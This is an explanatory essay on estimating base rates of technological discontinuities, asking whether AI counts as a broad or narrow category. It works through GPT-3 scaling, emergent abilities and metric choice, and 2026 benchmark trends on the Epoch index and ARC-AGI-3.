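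Each advance should belong to one subfield at the lowest level and count once in every category above it. The diesel engine would then count as a discontinuity in both diesel engines and engines, but not in cars.

If the hierarchy doesn't settle how broad a category is, people who don't know the discontinuity ratings should decide. They could work from a list of subfields with no dates or performance figures, while a separate group rates discontinuities without knowing the breadth labels. Blinding can't be perfect, because raters will already know about famous cases such as the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' airplane, but it would work better for less familiar technologies such as oscilloscopes and chromatography.

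Several people should do each job, and the researcher should report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people each call 21 of the 50 technologies broad, they will agree on about 51 percent by luck alone. Agreement on 40 of the 50 sounds impressive but gives a kappa of only 0.59. It would also leave ten disputed labels, which allow 1,024 different codings, and the researcher could run the comparison on all of them and publish the whole range.

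The results should also cover every level of the hierarchy, because a jump can be visible at one level and not at another. The Singer Building, for example, was a record among buildings but not among structures. For each level, the researcher could report the share of categories with any discontinuity, the number of discontinuities per subfield, and their typical size. Readers could then see whether broad categories were ahead at only one level.

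## Is artificial intelligence a broad category or a narrow one?

The AI Impacts researcher who raised the objection about breadth thought the right base rate for AI depended on this question. If AI is only one of many technologies within a category, its chance of a large, robust discontinuity should be well below the rate for whole categories. If AI is itself a broad category, like robotics, the researcher thought 42 percent was about right. (That figure came from categories that already looked promising, so using it assumes that AI does too.)

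The researcher leaned towards calling AI broad but wasn't sure this was useful for AI safety, since many jumps in a broad field might not matter. A jump in diagnosing cancer seemed unconcerning, while one in predicting geopolitics seemed more worrying. Suppose AI includes 20 abilities, each with an independent 3 percent chance of a discontinuity, and two of them are dangerous. The chance of a discontinuity somewhere in AI is then 46 percent, but the chance of a dangerous one is 6 percent.

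Sempere started from about a 10 percent chance that a typical technology has a discontinuity at all, and raised it to about 30 percent for AI. For technologies that do have one, he put the yearly chance at 1 percent, which he raised to 2 percent for AI. Over ten years, those figures imply about a 5.5 percent chance of a discontinuity for AI and a 1 percent chance for a typical technology. He admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment. His one specific reason was that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, was "maybe a discontinuity". He also noted that someone might argue that the estimates hold only while humans do the research.

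### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Several commenters disagreed with him, and part of the disagreement was about which metric to use. One pointed to perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

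A model that always splits its guess evenly among 20 tokens, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 20. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is a broad measure because predicting text from across the internet takes many kinds of knowledge.

OpenAI had noticed that perplexity fell along a regular curve as models got larger, and built GPT-3 to see whether the curve continued. It did, so one commenter called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress. Another replied that GPT-3 should be judged by how far it had lowered the best perplexity, and how soon, regardless of what the researchers expected. The second view is closer to AI Impacts' definition, since a model can be exactly where a scaling curve predicts and still arrive years early if somebody suddenly pays for a much larger model.

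Sempere thought that OpenAI had done something like that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Microsoft's Turing NLG, the largest language model four months earlier, had 17 billion. But Turing NLG was already 50 times the size of Google's BERT, the best-known model of late 2018, which had 340 million parameters and came out about 16 months before it. At that pace, another tenfold increase would take nine or ten months. GPT-3 took four, so it was only about half a year ahead of the trend in size.

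The first critic doubted that a surge in spending could cause a large discontinuity in AI. The critic estimated that a five-year American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about \$1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020. The computing power used in record training runs had been growing so fast that even this project would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend. That result depends heavily on the growth rate, since a 10,000-fold increase would equal about 13 years of progress if spending had been doubling only once a year.

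A third participant objected to choosing one metric in advance. GPT-3 might have been continuous in perplexity but discontinuous in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. This is the counting argument applied to abilities instead of subfields. The participant still thought GPT-3 probably wasn't a discontinuity in any of these abilities.

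### Jumps far larger than "big"

Even a reliable base rate for big discontinuities would be little help in estimating the likelihood of the much larger ones that some people fear from AI. The participant who had doubted several of Sempere's ratings made this point in the later discussion of them, comparing the feared scenario to one in which the first bomb able to destroy a city could also destroy the Earth. None of Sempere's twelve big discontinuities seemed close to that size.

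The base rate for big jumps barely narrows down the rate for enormous ones, because that rate depends on the exponent in the power law used earlier for jump sizes. If 24 percent of technologies have a big jump, the share with a jump ten times as big would be about 11 percent with an exponent of 0.35, 2.4 percent with an exponent of 1, and 0.24 percent with an exponent of 2.

The critic had other reasons for putting the probability below 5 percent. The concern was a jump around the time AI reaches human level, which is less likely than a jump at some point in its history. The field was also 60 years old and had attracted a great deal of effort, so researchers had probably found the easy improvements already. And nobody could identify a likely cause of a jump in AI, whereas physicists could have predicted the jump from nuclear weapons, though the critic wondered whether that was hindsight.

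The critic granted that a modest jump in AI's abilities might have unusually large effects, because AI matters more than most technologies. The critic also thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saw general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks were doing. If Yudkowsky is right, the discovery of general intelligence might resemble that of nuclear energy, and the history of ordinary technologies would be a poor guide to it.

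### Many uses, shared causes

AI has long been a broad category in the sense that it has many subfields. Speech recognition, translation, chess and robotics each had their own specialists and largely their own methods. But a single language model can now translate, write code and do arithmetic after one round of training. AI still has many uses, though its subfields increasingly improve for the same reasons.

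*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the main shared cause of improvement across tasks. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together, its error in predicting text falls smoothly, and its performance on many tasks tends to improve too.

By the earlier formula for correlated subfields, ten subfields that share 20 percent of their jumps offer as many chances for a discontinuity as 8.2 independent ones, and ten that share 90 percent offer as many as 1.9. (Both percentages are invented.) AI could therefore have become narrower, in the sense of offering fewer independent chances for a discontinuity, even as its uses multiplied. A shared jump would also not be diluted when progress is averaged across subfields.

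Breadth can be an ability in itself. Some people told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, was a discontinuity in the ability of a single system to play several games. AI Impacts hadn't investigated the claim, but asked whether anyone had tried to improve that metric before. If not, a jump in it would be less surprising.

A broad requirement can also cause jumps in narrow skills. A self-driving car has to be safe in all circumstances before people will let it drive alone, and by then it might be much better than a human at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts thinks this effect is probably weak, because it should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large discontinuities are rare. Also, new technology can usually help people do a job before it replaces them.

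### Chess and image recognition

The two AI case studies in AI Impacts' collection concern narrow abilities, and neither ability made ten years of progress at once. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* covers AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012. In an annual contest to label photographs, every team mislabelled at least 25 percent in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent in 2012. This was a jump of 3 years measured by the raw error rate, 4 years by its logarithm, or 6 years by its reciprocal. However, the contest had only two earlier years of results, too few to tell which curve they had been following.

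The chess ratings are a much longer and better trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the largest notable jump was in 2008 and amounted to four years' progress. The Swedish association that produces the ratings had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also rose sharply around then on two other lists whose hardware hadn't changed, so both the software and the computer probably contributed.

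The ratings show no substantial jump around 1997 either, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But they are for programs running on standard hardware, so they would not reflect a jump that came from a specially built machine.

The lack of a substantial discontinuity in two narrow abilities is weak evidence that narrow AI trends are smooth, and it can't show whether broad AI trends are more or less smooth than narrow ones.

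### Abrupt tasks and smooth averages

Language models provide a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same models on one task or on many. Ganguli and colleagues contrast smooth general improvement with sudden gains on particular tasks. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full model got 80 percent. Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on a particular task to the weather on a given day, which is harder to predict than the weather over a whole season. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also contrasts steady gains on broad benchmarks with specific abilities that are hard to predict.

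Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting an answer of $L$ tokens completely right is $p^L$. For a five-token answer:

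| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden new ability in the second, but not in the third.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. When they asked more questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also looked at sudden abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of these appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

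The choice of metric may not fully explain sudden gains in language models' abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used metrics that give partial credit on two sets of exam questions, and still found little progress until the models' prediction error fell below a threshold. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four BIG-Bench tasks where gains had been described as sudden, and found that the gains followed steep but smooth S-curves. The researchers could often predict where the steep part would begin from models that were barely better than chance. A review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that partial credit smooths some jumps but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

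A more basic problem for estimating a base rate of discontinuities is that these studies compare models by size, prediction error or some other measure of scale, not by date. The different sizes of GPT-3 came out together, so the rise from 8 to 80 percent doesn't show how many years early the ability arrived. An ability that improves steeply with scale will improve suddenly over time only if developers scale up quickly.

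If Turing NLG was about as good at three-digit addition as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's GPT-3 raised the record for language models from around 8 percent to 80 percent in four months. The record for the broader category of all machines didn't change, because pocket calculators had been adding three-digit numbers perfectly for decades.

### A broad index and a single benchmark

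The 2026 results show the same contrast between smooth progress on average and abrupt progress on individual tasks. The broad measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The institute estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

The largest step since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 was OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's table, it scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. That put it about seven months ahead of a trend of 8 points a year, or about two years ahead of the slower trend between GPT-4 and the previous best model.

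Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, looks far more abrupt. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The March score below comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper on the benchmark, and the July score from its page on Claude Opus 5. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction.

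| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month until July and then by another 32.5 points in six weeks, which put Astra about three months ahead of a linear trend. An exponential trend would have predicted a score of about 120 percent, which is impossible. In log odds, which have no upper limit, Astra's score was almost exactly on trend.

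Astra was about one month ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. According to Epoch's September page on the model, it scored 167, which is 4.5 points more than the best model of June, though the difference is approximate because the two scores come from different editions of the index. The trend is so fast that a change can be very noticeable without being far ahead of it, so a lead of about one month is consistent with ARC Prize's description of Astra as "a noticeable step-function change".

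The harness made about as much difference as six weeks of progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a similar arrangement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, that compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. A researcher who made the same mistake would record a jump of 92 points instead of 55.

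It would be easy to conclude that narrow measures of AI jump more than broad ones, but this comparison is weak evidence of that for several reasons:

- A percentage can't go above 100. At 7.4 points a month, a ten-year discontinuity on ARC-AGI-3 would need a gain of nearly 900 points, so the benchmark could never show one in its raw scores.
- Designers choose tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize makes each new version harder as models improve, with games that people can solve. Such a benchmark starts near zero and has plenty of room for a steep rise.
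- An index smooths progress by design, because it combines many tests. Its builders also choose how to space the points, so 14 points in 2026 needn't be the same amount of progress as 14 points in 2024.

It is also almost impossible for a model to meet the ten-year threshold on the index. At 14 points a year, a model would have to gain 140 points at once, whereas the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the best model of June 2026 was 36 points.

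### A change in pace

Epoch AI found clearer evidence that AI progress sped up than that it jumped. It found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, and since the lines needn't meet, there could also have been a small jump between them.

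The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which supports the idea that AI's subfields now share many causes of progress. But the measures aren't independent. They cover many of the same models, and a flaw common to several tests could make progress seem to speed up on all of them at once.

The pace may since have changed again. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had about doubled. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

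A change in pace can matter as much as a jump. The index rose by 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 points a year after it. Over five years, the faster rate would add 35 points, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate, even if no model was far ahead of the one before it.
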